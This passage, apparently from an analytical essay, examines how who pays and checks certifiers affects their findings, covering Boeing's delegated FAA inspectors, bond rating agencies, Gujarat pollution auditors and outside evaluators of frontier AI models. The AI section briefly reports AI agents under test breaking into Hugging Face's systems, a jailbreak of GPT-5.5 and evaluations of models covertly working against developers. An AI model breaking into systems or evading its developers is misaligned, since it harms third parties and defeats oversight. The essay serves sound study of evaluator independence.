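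Different questions could explain more of it. Boeing wrote and ran the 2019 survey alone, while Integrity Lab developed its questions with the FAA, so the two surveys may have measured different things. Boeing also had an interest in showing progress and did not release the full results. Still, 49.4 percent of respondents in 2022 thought interference was becoming less of a problem and only 5.6 percent thought it was getting worse, so conditions probably did improve somewhat.

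The FAA's figure of 35 percent, from a year earlier, is hard to reconcile with 13.9 percent. If the true share in 2021 had been 13.9 percent, a random sample of 32 would have included 11 or more such people only about 3 times in 1,000. The FAA's interviews covered a broader range of concerns, which may explain much of the gap. Unit members may also have told the regulator things they would not put in a survey for their employer.

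In 2022, more respondents feared retaliation than had encountered interference, so at least 10 percent must have been worried about reporting interference without having experienced any. An employer can benefit from such fears without doing anything to the people who have them.

### What the expert panel added

Congress required the expert panel's review in a law passed after the 737 MAX crashes. The panel conducted more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees, each lasting at least an hour, and analysed seven surveys that Boeing and two of its unions had run. It looked mainly for themes in the answers instead of counting them, so its findings can't show whether interference had fallen by two thirds.

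Besides the risks to pay and furlough rankings, the panel found that unit members' careers could suffer if they raised safety concerns or made decisions unfavourable to the company. Managers who decided pay and promotions could also be responsible for investigating safety reports from their own part of the organization. Employees distrusted the anonymity of Speak Up, Boeing's internal reporting system, and preferred to tell their managers. Telling a manager works well if the manager is sympathetic, but not if the complaint is about that manager.

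Some interviewees said that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. Such briefings are normal, but they may have made people more guarded and so led the panel to hear about less retaliation than occurred. The panel asked Boeing for figures on whether its protective measures were working, but Boeing did not provide any.

Other findings suggest that company pressure does not explain all of the unit's problems. Some interviewees said that people perceived heated discussions about compliance as interference. Engineers have to argue about whether a design meets a rule, and a unit member who loses an argument on its merits may still feel pressured. The panel also heard that FAA staff had asked unit members to report on matters outside their delegated work, such as Boeing's control of its suppliers. Experienced unit members were also leaving, which would cause more honest errors regardless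 of what Boeing's managers did.

### The penalties

In August 2020, the FAA proposed two penalties totalling $1.25 million for events at Boeing's plant in South Carolina. The larger one, $1,066,655, covered the improper reporting lines and alleged interference by managers from outside the ODA organization between September 2018 and May 2019. The smaller one, $184,522, concerned an inspection of a Boeing 787-9 on 26 February 2020. Claims Journal (2020) reported that the FAA had sent Boeing letters in June 2019 and March 2020 saying it was investigating possible undue pressure. The dates suggest that these letters led to the two penalties.

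Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle both cases, about 97 percent of what the FAA had proposed (FAA, 2021). The agency separately imposed $5.4 million in penalties because Boeing had not kept to a 2015 agreement to improve its compliance with FAA rules.

In September 2025, the FAA proposed penalties of $3,139,319 against Boeing. They covered the pressure on the unit member over the 737 MAX, hundreds of quality violations at two factories, and two unairworthy aircraft that Boeing had presented for certificates. The total therefore doesn't show how seriously the FAA took the interference. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Boeing was reviewing the proposal and pointed to a safety and quality plan introduced the year before. Boeing had 30 days to respond, so it could still challenge the FAA's findings.

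This incident came after Boeing had paid the first penalties, reorganized the management of its unit members and retrained its managers. Those steps evidently hadn't ended interference, although one incident among more than 1,000 unit members can't show how common interference was.

The sums were small for Boeing. The Senate staff estimated that the 737 MAX crashes and grounding cost the company more than $20 billion, over 16,000 times the settlement for interference.

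The FAA could also threaten Boeing's delegated authority. In June 2022, it renewed that authority for three years instead of the usual five and asked Boeing to protect unit members better.

### Did any finding change?

Pressure gives a certifier a reason to change a finding, but she may refuse. None of the surveys or penalty cases identifies a unit member who changed one because of pressure.

Several cases point the other way. In both 2020 cases, the FAA found that the unit members had done their duty despite the alleged interference and had made sure the aircraft were safe before issuing certificates. They therefore did not bend, judged by what an independent certifier would have found. Kucera reported the discrepancies in GE's engine although they put the schedule at risk. One of the people the FAA interviewed in 2021 said, "I feel undue pressure but I stand up to it." Another, who also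 often had to resist, described meetings in which colleagues called the unit member's position flawed and said the finding could go ahead without the FAA.

In the 2025 case, the unit member had concluded that the aircraft did not comply, so signing would have meant knowingly overstating its compliance. The FAA's announcement shows that the member was pressured to sign, but not whether the member did.

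These cases probably make unit members look more resistant to pressure than they were, because people who resisted are easier to find. They can describe the pressure and come out of it well, whereas members who gave way would have to admit that they had approved something they should have rejected. An engineer who asked for one test fewer than usual might not even realize that she had given way.

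The penalty cases also concern finished aircraft, where an inspector compares a part with a drawing. Deciding whether a safety assessment is good enough takes more judgement, so pressure could change a unit member's finding without leaving an obvious violation. The resistance of inspectors in South Carolina is therefore weak evidence that the engineers who assessed MCAS also resisted pressure. The 2016 survey is closer in time to the MCAS assessment, but it covered work on several Boeing aircraft and did not measure what happened to respondents' findings.

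The reported pressure is more consistent with unit members withholding concerns from the FAA than with them signing false approvals. In 2021, the FAA wrote that Boeing's culture appeared to make it harder for unit members to communicate openly with the agency, and one interviewee was "very aware" that nobody appreciated concerns being raised. If a unit member doesn't share a doubt with the FAA, the agency may approve a design that it would otherwise have questioned, even though the member has signed nothing false. Something similar happened with the questions about the MCAS sensor, though there is no direct evidence that fear kept those questions inside Boeing.

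### Pressure inside the FAA

FAA employees described similar pressure, although Boeing did not pay them. After the second 737 MAX crash, the agency commissioned a survey of its safety staff, which a contractor conducted in late 2019, with focus groups in early 2020. Employees and managers reported strong pressure from industry, and one said the message was "Don't rock the boat with Boeing", according to Shepardson of Reuters. Many said companies would take a dispute to the FAA's senior leaders or to Congress if an employee seemed to be in their way.

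According to the Senate staff, 49 percent of the employees who responded believed that the FAA would not address safety concerns or incidents, and 34 percent gave fear of retribution as one reason people did not report safety issues. Like Boeing's surveys, this survey measured beliefs, and employees were probably more critical than usual so soon after two crashes.

Boeing could complain to people who had power over an FAA engineer's career or her agency's budget, though it could not cut her salary. Mike Dostert, another FAA engineer, told the Senate staff that the agency selected and rewarded managers for supporting industry positions. He also reported, secondhand, that senior managers' bonuses depended partly on meeting industry's schedules.

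The named cases in which someone overruled a strict finding occurred at the FAA, not among Boeing's unit members. Most come from Michael Collins, the former FAA engineer who described how managers rejected a fireproof enclosure for the 787's battery. He told the Senate staff that the FAA approved the 737 MAX's rudder controls even though at least 13 of its engineers, one pilot and four managers objected to the method of showing compliance. He said the agency also went against an engineer's recommendation when it approved a 737 MAX fuel pump with inadequate protection for its electrical circuit.

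FAA employees also told the expert panel about agreements between Boeing and FAA managers that overruled decisions by unit members and by the FAA team overseeing them, without consulting either. In those instances, Boeing could get a more favourable decision from FAA managers even if the unit member did not give in to pressure.

The battery is the strongest of Collins's cases, because the FAA later required the kind of enclosure that its managers had rejected. The number of people who objected to the rudder controls suggests that the dispute was more than a personal quarrel, though it doesn't prove that they were right or that Boeing's wishes decided the matter. All these accounts describe managers being too lenient, which is partly to be expected from whistleblowers, since an engineer whose manager insisted on an unnecessary test would have less reason to contact a Senate committee.

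Collins said the FAA's safety culture began to decline with a contentious 2001 rule on fuel tanks, eight years before Boeing received its ODA. If he is right, the ODA system did not start the pressure on FAA managers. Replacing Boeing's unit members with FAA staff would then end Boeing's control over the certifiers' pay but not its influence over the agency's senior managers.

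## What happened when the payer or the inspector changed

If certifiers favor whoever pays them, their findings should become stricter when the payer has less influence over them. In a few cases, someone changed the payer or the inspector and recorded the results. These cases are better evidence than emails or surveys of what certifiers would have found under a different payer or inspector, although most of them involved several changes at once.

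### S&P before and after 1974

Between 1970 and 1974, Moody's charged issuers for bond ratings while S&P still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the grades that the two agencies gave to the same company bonds before and after S&P switched in July 1974. If $S$ is S&P's average grade and $M$ is Moody's, with higher numbers meaning safer bonds, the effect of the switch is

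$$(S - M)_{\text{after}} - (S - M)_{\text{before}}$$

Comparing the two agencies' grades removes the effects of most other changes in the 1970s, such as a recession or a general change in the kinds of bonds on sale, because these would affect both. It can't rule out the effects of anything else that S&P alone did differently from 1974 onward.

S&P's grades were lower than Moody's before the switch and no different afterwards. They rose only for bonds that were likely to bring S&P higher fees or had lower credit quality. In a summary written before the paper's publication, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) put the average rise at about 20 percent of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. The rise lowered the interest rate by roughly 10 basis points and saved an issuer $51,000 a year, which implies a bond of about $51 million.

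The two agencies' agreement after 1974 doesn't show which of the earlier grades was right. S&P may have been too strict while investors were paying, because it knew less about the issuers. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues for this reading. An agency paid by an issuer should have more private information about it, and the paper found that the issuer-paid agencies' more optimistic grades predicted higher future profits. After switching to issuer pay, these agencies also predicted defaults more accurately and promptly, relative to agencies that investors paid. Dealers quoted narrower gaps between buying and selling prices for bonds on which the two kinds of agency disagreed, as one would expect if the issuer-paid grades contained new information.

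Private information could explain why weaker companies' grades rose most, since those companies are harder to judge from outside. It less obviously explains why grades rose mainly where the fees were high, because the public usually already knows the most about the companies that sell the largest bonds.

S&P might have both learned more about issuers, which would have reduced its honest errors, and started to favour them slightly. The test can't separate these two effects, because S&P's access to information may have changed along with its payer.

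Even if S&P raised ratings only to please the companies paying for them, the rise was small. But S&P was rating ordinary corporate bonds for many customers, so the result is a poor guide to how much an agency might inflate ratings for a dozen banks that supply most of its mortgage business.

### Agencies that investors pay

Egan-Jones is a US rating agency that charges investors, and its ratings have counted for regulatory purposes since 2007. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) cites a study by Bruno and colleagues, which found that Egan-Jones reacted to changing economic conditions faster than Moody's and responded more evenly to good and bad news. The second result is more telling, because an agency protecting issuers would be slow mainly with bad news.

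Egan-Jones could be faster than Moody's simply because it reviews bonds more often. In Fazeli's data, Egan-Jones took a rating action on a bond every 83 days on average, and Moody's every 241. But investors may be paying Egan-Jones for frequent updates, which issuers have little reason to want.

Another study, by Strobl and Xia, compared an issuer-paid agency's ratings with an investor-paid agency's ratings of the same companies. The gap between them was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Differences in the agencies' methods don't easily explain that pattern, though they could explain a constant gap.

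Investors have their own reasons to want generous grades, and Fazeli looked for signs that Egan-Jones supplied them. US insurers must hold capital against their bonds, and the amount depends on the ratings:

| Rating | Capital required per $100 of bonds |
| --- | --- |
| AAA to A- | $0.40 |
| BBB+ to BBB- | $1.30 |
| BB+ to BB- | $4.60 |
| B+ to B- | $10 |

Suppose Moody's gives a bond the equivalent of BBB+ and S&P gives it A-. When a bond has two ratings, the capital rules for insurers use the lower one, so an insurer with $10 million of the bond needs $130,000 of capital. If Egan-Jones then rates it A, the rules use the second lowest of the three ratings, which is A-, and the insurer needs only $40,000. If S&P had also rated the bond BBB+, the Egan-Jones rating would not have changed the requirement. An investor-paid agency can therefore save its customers money by rating generously, but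 only on some bonds.

Insurers also like bonds that pay more interest than others in the same capital category. Fazeli studied 768 ratings that Egan-Jones gave to newly issued bonds between 2013 and 2015, and ranked the bonds in each category by how much more interest they paid than US government debt. He allowed for the issuer's size, profits, debts and other factors. The odds of a better rating were about 2.8 times as high for the quarter of bonds that paid the most as for the quarter that paid the least. Higher interest usually reflects higher risk, so one would expect an honest agency to rate the higher-paying bonds lower, if it rated them differently at all. Moody's ratings had no clear relationship with interest.

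Some of his other results fit this account less well. If Egan-Jones wanted to save insurers capital, it should have been most generous to bonds just below a category boundary. It was somewhat more generous to those just below A-, but stricter with those just below BBB-. Oxford Law Blogs' *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, a later summary by Fazeli, describes the effect as stronger where a better rating could reduce the capital charge, which is more definite than the 2020 results. The link with interest also appeared in a small sample of riskier bonds, which insurers mostly avoid. When he pooled the two agencies' later ratings of the safer bonds, the difference in how they treated high-interest bonds was no longer statistically clear.

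In that pooled comparison, Moody's was stricter than Egan-Jones on the safer bonds, even though issuers were paying Moody's. If payment by issuers were the only source of leniency, one would expect Moody's to be more lenient. This doesn't show that Egan-Jones was too lenient, because Fazeli did not check which agency's ratings better predicted defaults.

The rating an investor wants depends on what the investor owns. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarizes a study in which participants' ratings leaned towards the client investor's position. This bias was smaller when the rated company's investors were more sophisticated, and so presumably better able to spot it. Changing who pays may therefore replace one bias with another, and the new bias may not always favour high ratings.

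### When there was no business left to win

Lucas (2023), a former mortgage securities analyst, believes that ratings would not become accurate if issuers stopped paying for them. In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, Lucas uses the collapse of the mortgage market as a test. Sales of new subprime securities fell from $509 billion in 2006 to almost nothing after 2007. S&P could therefore no longer win new subprime deals by keeping its old ratings high, and getting them right would have helped its reputation.

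Lucas then compared S&P's ratings with forecasts by the bank UBS. In July 2008, UBS analysts identified 257 subprime bonds that they expected to lose all their principal, and all 257 eventually did. At the time of the forecast, S&P still rated 39 of them, or 15 percent, investment grade and only 36 at CC, which Lucas considers the one appropriate grade for a bond certain to default. Three months earlier, UBS had named 292 bonds that it expected to lose at least some principal, and S&P still rated 24 of those AAA.

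Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked skill. For decades, issuers had paid for ratings and regulators had required them, so S&P could make money without being good at judging credit, and it gradually lost that skill. On this view, if someone else paid for the ratings, the same analysts would still produce them. He would instead make the agencies earn part of their income by selling credit research to investors, who would pay only if the research was good.

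His test is useful because the agency stayed the same but could no longer hope for new fees. However, S&P still had other business with the same banks, and it later acknowledged that it had avoided downgrading mortgage securities because doing so could hurt its business. An agency might also delay a mass downgrade no matter who paid it, because the downgrade would mean admitting that the original ratings were badly wrong.

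The benchmark also has a problem, because Lucas helped write the UBS research. His involvement matters less for the July forecast, which proved right. But S&P had already cut 85 percent of those 257 bonds to junk, which looks more like slowness than an inability to see the losses.

Griffin and Tang found that, at one agency, the surveillance team judged CDOs more accurately than the team that rated new deals, and the difference between their assessments predicted later downgrades. This suggests that lack of skill was not the whole problem. The agency evidently employed people who could see the risks, but they did not deal with arrangers who might take a deal elsewhere.

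Lucas's explanation is also hard to classify. If analysts had lost the ability to judge credit, their ratings in 2008 were honest errors, because they would have made the same mistakes whoever paid them that year. But those errors would still have resulted from decades of issuers paying S&P.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire and pay an auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. The safeguards seemed reasonable. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

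Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. About half continued as before. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could no longer choose.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. (Some proposals for AI auditors include a pool of this kind.)
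- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid accurate auditors more than inaccurate ones.

They also arranged unannounced re-checks at some of the plants that had kept the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the re-checks showed 59 percent over it. In 73 percent of the auditors' reports, the reading fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 percent of the re-checks.

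Honest mistakes would not cluster just under a legal limit. The re-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, so some auditors had apparently written down an ordinary passing result without measuring anything. The low price of audits also suggests that auditors skipped work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000.

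Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of all readings as within the limit. The reforms cut this by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 or 6 percent of readings. Some false reporting continued, since readings just under the limit were still more common in the new auditors' reports than in the re-checks.

Many audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant in the reformed system than at a plant that had hired it directly. More honest or more competent auditors joining the reformed system can't explain this difference. It also shows that the firms knew how to take an accurate reading. (When the researchers compared the same firms' errors directly with the re-checks, the difference was similar in direction but less certain, because they had far fewer readings.)

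In Gujarat, the same firms reported truthfully at one plant and falsely at another in the same season, which is unusually good evidence that they knowingly inflated their assessments. This looks more like a business decision than an unconscious bias, although some psychologists have argued that auditors who are closely involved with a client can't be impartial even if they try.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system than at plants under the old one. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants responded most because an accurate report exposed mainly them to severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases when a plant was less than 1.5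 times over the limit, but in more than 70 percent when a plant was over by a factor of ten. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely high readings at plants under the old system, and capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11.

### Why the experiment can't isolate the payer

Every plant in the reformed system got all the changes together, so the experiment measures the combined effect of the new payment arrangement, random assignment, re-checks and bonuses. The fee was also higher. An auditor who could not afford to take samples for 24,000 rupees could afford to for 45,000, and might have done so even if the plant had been paying.

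Duflo and colleagues also think the four changes depended on each other. If a pool paid the auditors but plants could still choose them, lenient auditors would still get more work. If auditors were assigned at random but nobody re-checked their work, they could accept a bribe or keep the fee without measuring. Testing every combination of the four changes would have meant splitting the plants into 16 groups of about 30, which would have been too small to give clear results.

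When the bonuses began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. This suggests the bonuses made a difference, but their timing wasn't randomized, so something else that year could also have contributed.

The other hint comes from plants under the old system, which still chose and paid their auditors. Auditors did not expect re-checks at these plants, but they reported more accurately there after one of their plants was re-checked. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative. If it holds, checking made auditors more truthful even though the payer had not changed.

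### Alternating weeks at Boeing

The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the two crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production problems. FAA inspectors issued them instead.

In August 2023, FAA oversight officials asked their superiors to give the authority back to Boeing because, they said, its quality was steadily improving. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that the FAA's own data showed quality getting worse. Senator Maria Cantwell cited the finding in a letter to the FAA, according to which the number of problems per inspection was rising (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). Such a rise can also mean that inspectors are looking harder, and the inspector general's report called it "expected", but it was hardly evidence that quality was steadily improving.

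In January 2024, before senior officials could approve the request, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The FAA had issued every 737 MAX certificate since 2019, so an FAA inspector must have certified that aircraft too. The inspector was not on Boeing's payroll but still missed the fault, perhaps because a final inspection comes too late to reveal everything that happened in the factory.

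The officials who made the request did not work for Boeing either. They may have misread the data or wanted to free their inspectors for other work. The inspector general recommended that the FAA set specific, measurable criteria for Boeing to meet before regaining the authority, and the FAA agreed to do so by 30 September 2025.

That September, the FAA began a comparison in which Boeing's unit members and FAA inspectors issued the certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) reported that eight months of data showed "comparable production quality findings" under both arrangements, and it returned full authority to Boeing on 20 July 2026.

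Alternating weeks between the unit members and the FAA's inspectors allows a good comparison, because the factory, the workers and the type of aircraft stay nearly the same. If the unit members were overlooking defects to keep deliveries on schedule, they should have recorded fewer than the FAA's inspectors did.

The FAA's announcement gives no figures and doesn't define "comparable". The comparison's power to detect leniency depends on how common the defects were. If each side inspected 200 aircraft and FAA inspectors found a serious defect in 10 of theirs, unit members who missed a fifth of such defects would find about 8. Even if both sides were equally strict, chance would produce a gap at least that large roughly three times in four. If the FAA's inspectors had recorded 2,000 minor defects and the unit members 1,600, the difference would be obvious. The test could therefore have given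 strong evidence about leniency on minor defects but almost none about leniency on rare, serious ones.

Boeing also knew that the FAA was comparing the two, and it wanted its authority back. During the trial, its managers therefore had good reason not to pressure the unit members, who had good reason to be thorough. The results are good evidence that unit members can inspect an aircraft as well as the FAA can, but much weaker evidence of what will happen when a delivery is late and nobody is comparing. In Gujarat, competent auditors reported accurately when they expected a re-check and falsely otherwise. The FAA has promised to continue inspections and audits. How closely these cover the certificates that unit members issue may matter more than the results of the trial.

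The comparison also provides no evidence about how unit members assess new designs, because an airworthiness inspection only checks whether a finished aircraft matches its design.

### What each test changed

| Test | Who paid | Who chose the certifier | How others checked the work | Who did the certifying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S&P, 1974 | Investors, then issuers | Issuers gained influence | No known change | Same agency |
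| Egan-Jones and Moody's | Investors or issuers | Investors or issuers | No known difference | Different agencies |
| S&P, 2007–09 | No change, but almost no new subprime deals | No change | More public attention | Same agency |
| Gujarat | Plants or a central pool | Plants or a random draw | Re-checks and bonuses added | Many of the same firms |
| Boeing and the FAA, 2025–26 | Boeing or the government | Boeing or the FAA | The FAA compared their findings | Different inspectors |

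S&P's 1974 switch comes closest to changing the payer alone, and its grades moved by only a fifth of a category. The change in Gujarat was much larger, but the reform there also included checking. This doesn't show that checking matters more than payment, because the starting points were so different. S&P had a reputation to protect and investors who could compare its grades with Moody's. A Gujarat auditor was selling a report that the regulator barely read, for less than an honest one cost to produce.

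Checking was also unusually easy in Gujarat. An engineer could take a second sample from the same chimney a few days later, and the two readings should roughly agree. A forecast that a bond will be repaid over ten years can't be checked against the outcome in time to help the buyer. A second agency could repeat the analysis, but it would miss an error if it relied on the same wrong assumption about house prices.

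Aircraft designs fall in between. The FAA could have its own engineers redo a random share of the unit members' safety findings without warning. For MCAS, the engineers would also have needed Boeing's internal hazard records.

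## Who tests frontier AI models and what developers control

An outside evaluator can't examine an unreleased AI model unless its developer cooperates. The developer holds the model, the training data and the logs of what the model has done, much as Boeing held the hazard records that the FAA would have needed to understand MCAS.

An evaluator typically gives a model questions or scenarios and analyses the responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some evaluators look for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and others for bad behaviour, such as lying. The developer then decides whether to release the model. Most concern is about the most capable models, known as frontier models, especially those of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

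### Four kinds of evaluator

Developers' own staff make the main assessment. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes a process in which internal teams test what a model can do and then whether its safeguards are adequate, while outsiders supplement their work. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, OpenAI used a scale it had written itself to rate three new models "High" for their capabilities in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but not in AI self-improvement.

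An internal tester is in much the same position as a Boeing unit member. The company pays her and decides whether to promote her, and she knows the product better than an outsider would. But a unit member also answers to the FAA, which can inspect her evidence and remove her, while the tester answers only to the company. OpenAI added safeguards because of the High ratings, so its testers can evidently deliver unwelcome results. We can't tell from this whether testers with a different employer would have added a High rating for self-improvement.

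A developer can also hire a contractor. Anthropic chose Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first "embedded" evaluator, which will work inside the company. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group, so Accenture could lose much more than the evaluation fee if a harsh report damaged the relationship. Irregular, a private security company, has also tested models for OpenAI, which listed it under its former name, Pattern Labs, in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). Some organizations have several sources of income. Epoch AI, a research group, is funded mostly by grants and donations but also takes money from large AI companies such as Google, and it built a mathematics test for AI models with OpenAI.

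A contractor that the developer chooses and pays resembles a rating agency. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn that many assessors are small and could become dependent on one company's contracts. They add that an assessor's staff may own shares in a developer or hope to work for one, as some rating analysts hoped to work for the firms they rated.

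An AI contractor has less leverage than Moody's had, because issuers needed ratings to reach regulated investors, while an AI developer can find customers without any outside evaluation. The contractor also has no common scale. The lack of technical standards makes different assessors' results difficult to compare, according to the Frontier Model Forum, so a lenient evaluation is harder to spot than a lenient AAA rating.

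METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, refuses payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. It reports that its money comes from foundations, individuals, the UK AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

METR is closer to an investor-paid agency such as Egan-Jones, because its funders want to know about the risks rather than sell the product. But donors who give because they fear AI might prefer alarming findings, just as insurers may want generous ratings on high-yielding bonds. Unlike an investor-paid agency, which can rate a company from its public accounts, METR can learn little about an unreleased model from public documents.

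Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. It resembles the FAA's own engineers, whom Boeing did not pay, but it lacks their legal powers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with AISI and its American counterpart as voluntary.

AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 illustrate the difference. AISI's experts took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that tests it had organized confirmed this. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that AISI could not properly check the final version, and concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe. AISI may have had a technical difficulty or too little time, but an FAA engineer who could not check a repair could withhold approval until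 someone fixed the problem.

### What a developer can give or withhold

An evaluator may need several things from a developer besides money:

| | Own team | Paid contractor | Unpaid evaluator | Government institute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who provides the money | Developer | Developer | Donors | Taxpayers |
| Who chooses the evaluator | Developer | Developer | Developer, by invitation | Developer, by agreeing to tests |
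| Who supplies unreleased models and records | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Who sets the time allowed | Developer | Developer, by contract | Developer, by agreement | Developer, by agreement |
| Who controls publication | Developer | Depends on the contract | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement |
| What the evaluator could lose | A job | The next contract | The next invitation | The next agreement |

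Refusing payment changes only the first row of the table. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that used non-public information. The contributors included staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such assessments. These staff know the arrangements well but also stand to gain from better terms.

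Time can matter as much as access. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigate on site for two days and later invited them back, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The researchers had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

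If they missed something for that reason, they made an honest error, because an evaluator with no ties to OpenAI would also have missed it in the same six days. A developer can therefore get a more favourable finding even from an impartial evaluator by limiting what the evaluator has time to see.

Publication has been the most disputed of these matters. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed. But as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. OpenAI replied that it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with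 before decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones.

Anthropic's distinction has an innocent purpose, since a new evaluator may not know which details are sensitive. But it also gives the evaluator a reason to be agreeable in its first report, because a good relationship may earn it more freedom later.

A description of how a company trains its models could help a rival catch up, but it may also be the best evidence of how dangerous those models are. An evaluator and a developer can therefore sincerely disagree about whether to redact it. The public can't see the deleted passage, so it can't judge whether the developer was protecting a trade secret or its reputation.

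### Dependence without payment

METR relies largely on invitations from developers. Of the 15 model evaluations listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, 12 were partnerships with the developer, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone could download and run, so METR could test them without asking. Without an invitation from OpenAI, METR would have had to wait for a model's release and then test it as an ordinary customer.

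The condition for inflating a rating in the model of Bolton and colleagues can be adapted to an evaluator that charges nothing. Let $A$ be the value of future access to the evaluator, $d$ the amount by which a strict finding raises the chance of losing that access, $c$ the chance that the public discovers a softened finding, and $\rho$ what the evaluator would then lose. Softening pays if

$$d\,A > c\,\rho$$

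Suppose future access is worth $10 million and a strict finding makes its loss five percentage points more likely. The evaluator then gains $500,000 from softening, although nobody has paid it anything. If exposure would cost it $71 million in donations and has a 2 percent chance of happening, the expected loss is $1.42 million and the evaluator does better to stay strict. If confidentiality rules cut the chance of exposure to half a percent, the expected loss falls to $355,000, and softening pays. (Only the $71 million is a real figure, and few evaluators would put their choices in these terms.)

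Barnes, who founded METR, acknowledged that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". She gave two examples: some developers provided free access to models, even when METR was not evaluating anything, and METR was willing at the time to take donations from some of their employees. METR has since stopped accepting money from employees of frontier AI companies.

Developers also have reasons not to punish a strict evaluator. An evaluation reassures the public only if the evaluator seems independent, and dropping METR after a critical report would attract attention. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR three months after the report on the Hugging Face attack, though its scope was narrower than METR had proposed.

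An evaluator can also refuse to assess a model. In February 2026, Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Apollo's *Scheming research*. Anthropic could release the model without any assessment from Apollo, whereas an arranger that one rating agency turned down still needed a rating from another.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire.

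In 2024, Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o1 before release and published its own paper alongside OpenAI's report, according to Apollo's *18-month update* (2024). Now six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, assessing whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. The blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions limit what readers can check.

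Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Apollo is still much freer to speak than a Boeing unit member, who had no comparable right to publish her doubts.

In other respects, the evaluators will know less than unit members did. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. A unit member, as an employee, could email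 a colleague, as one did to ask about the MCAS sensor.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, that it expected to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they could ask to speak to more employees. These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised, although early caution is reasonable for a company letting outsiders see its most valuable secrets.

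The four agreements also differ from one another:

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
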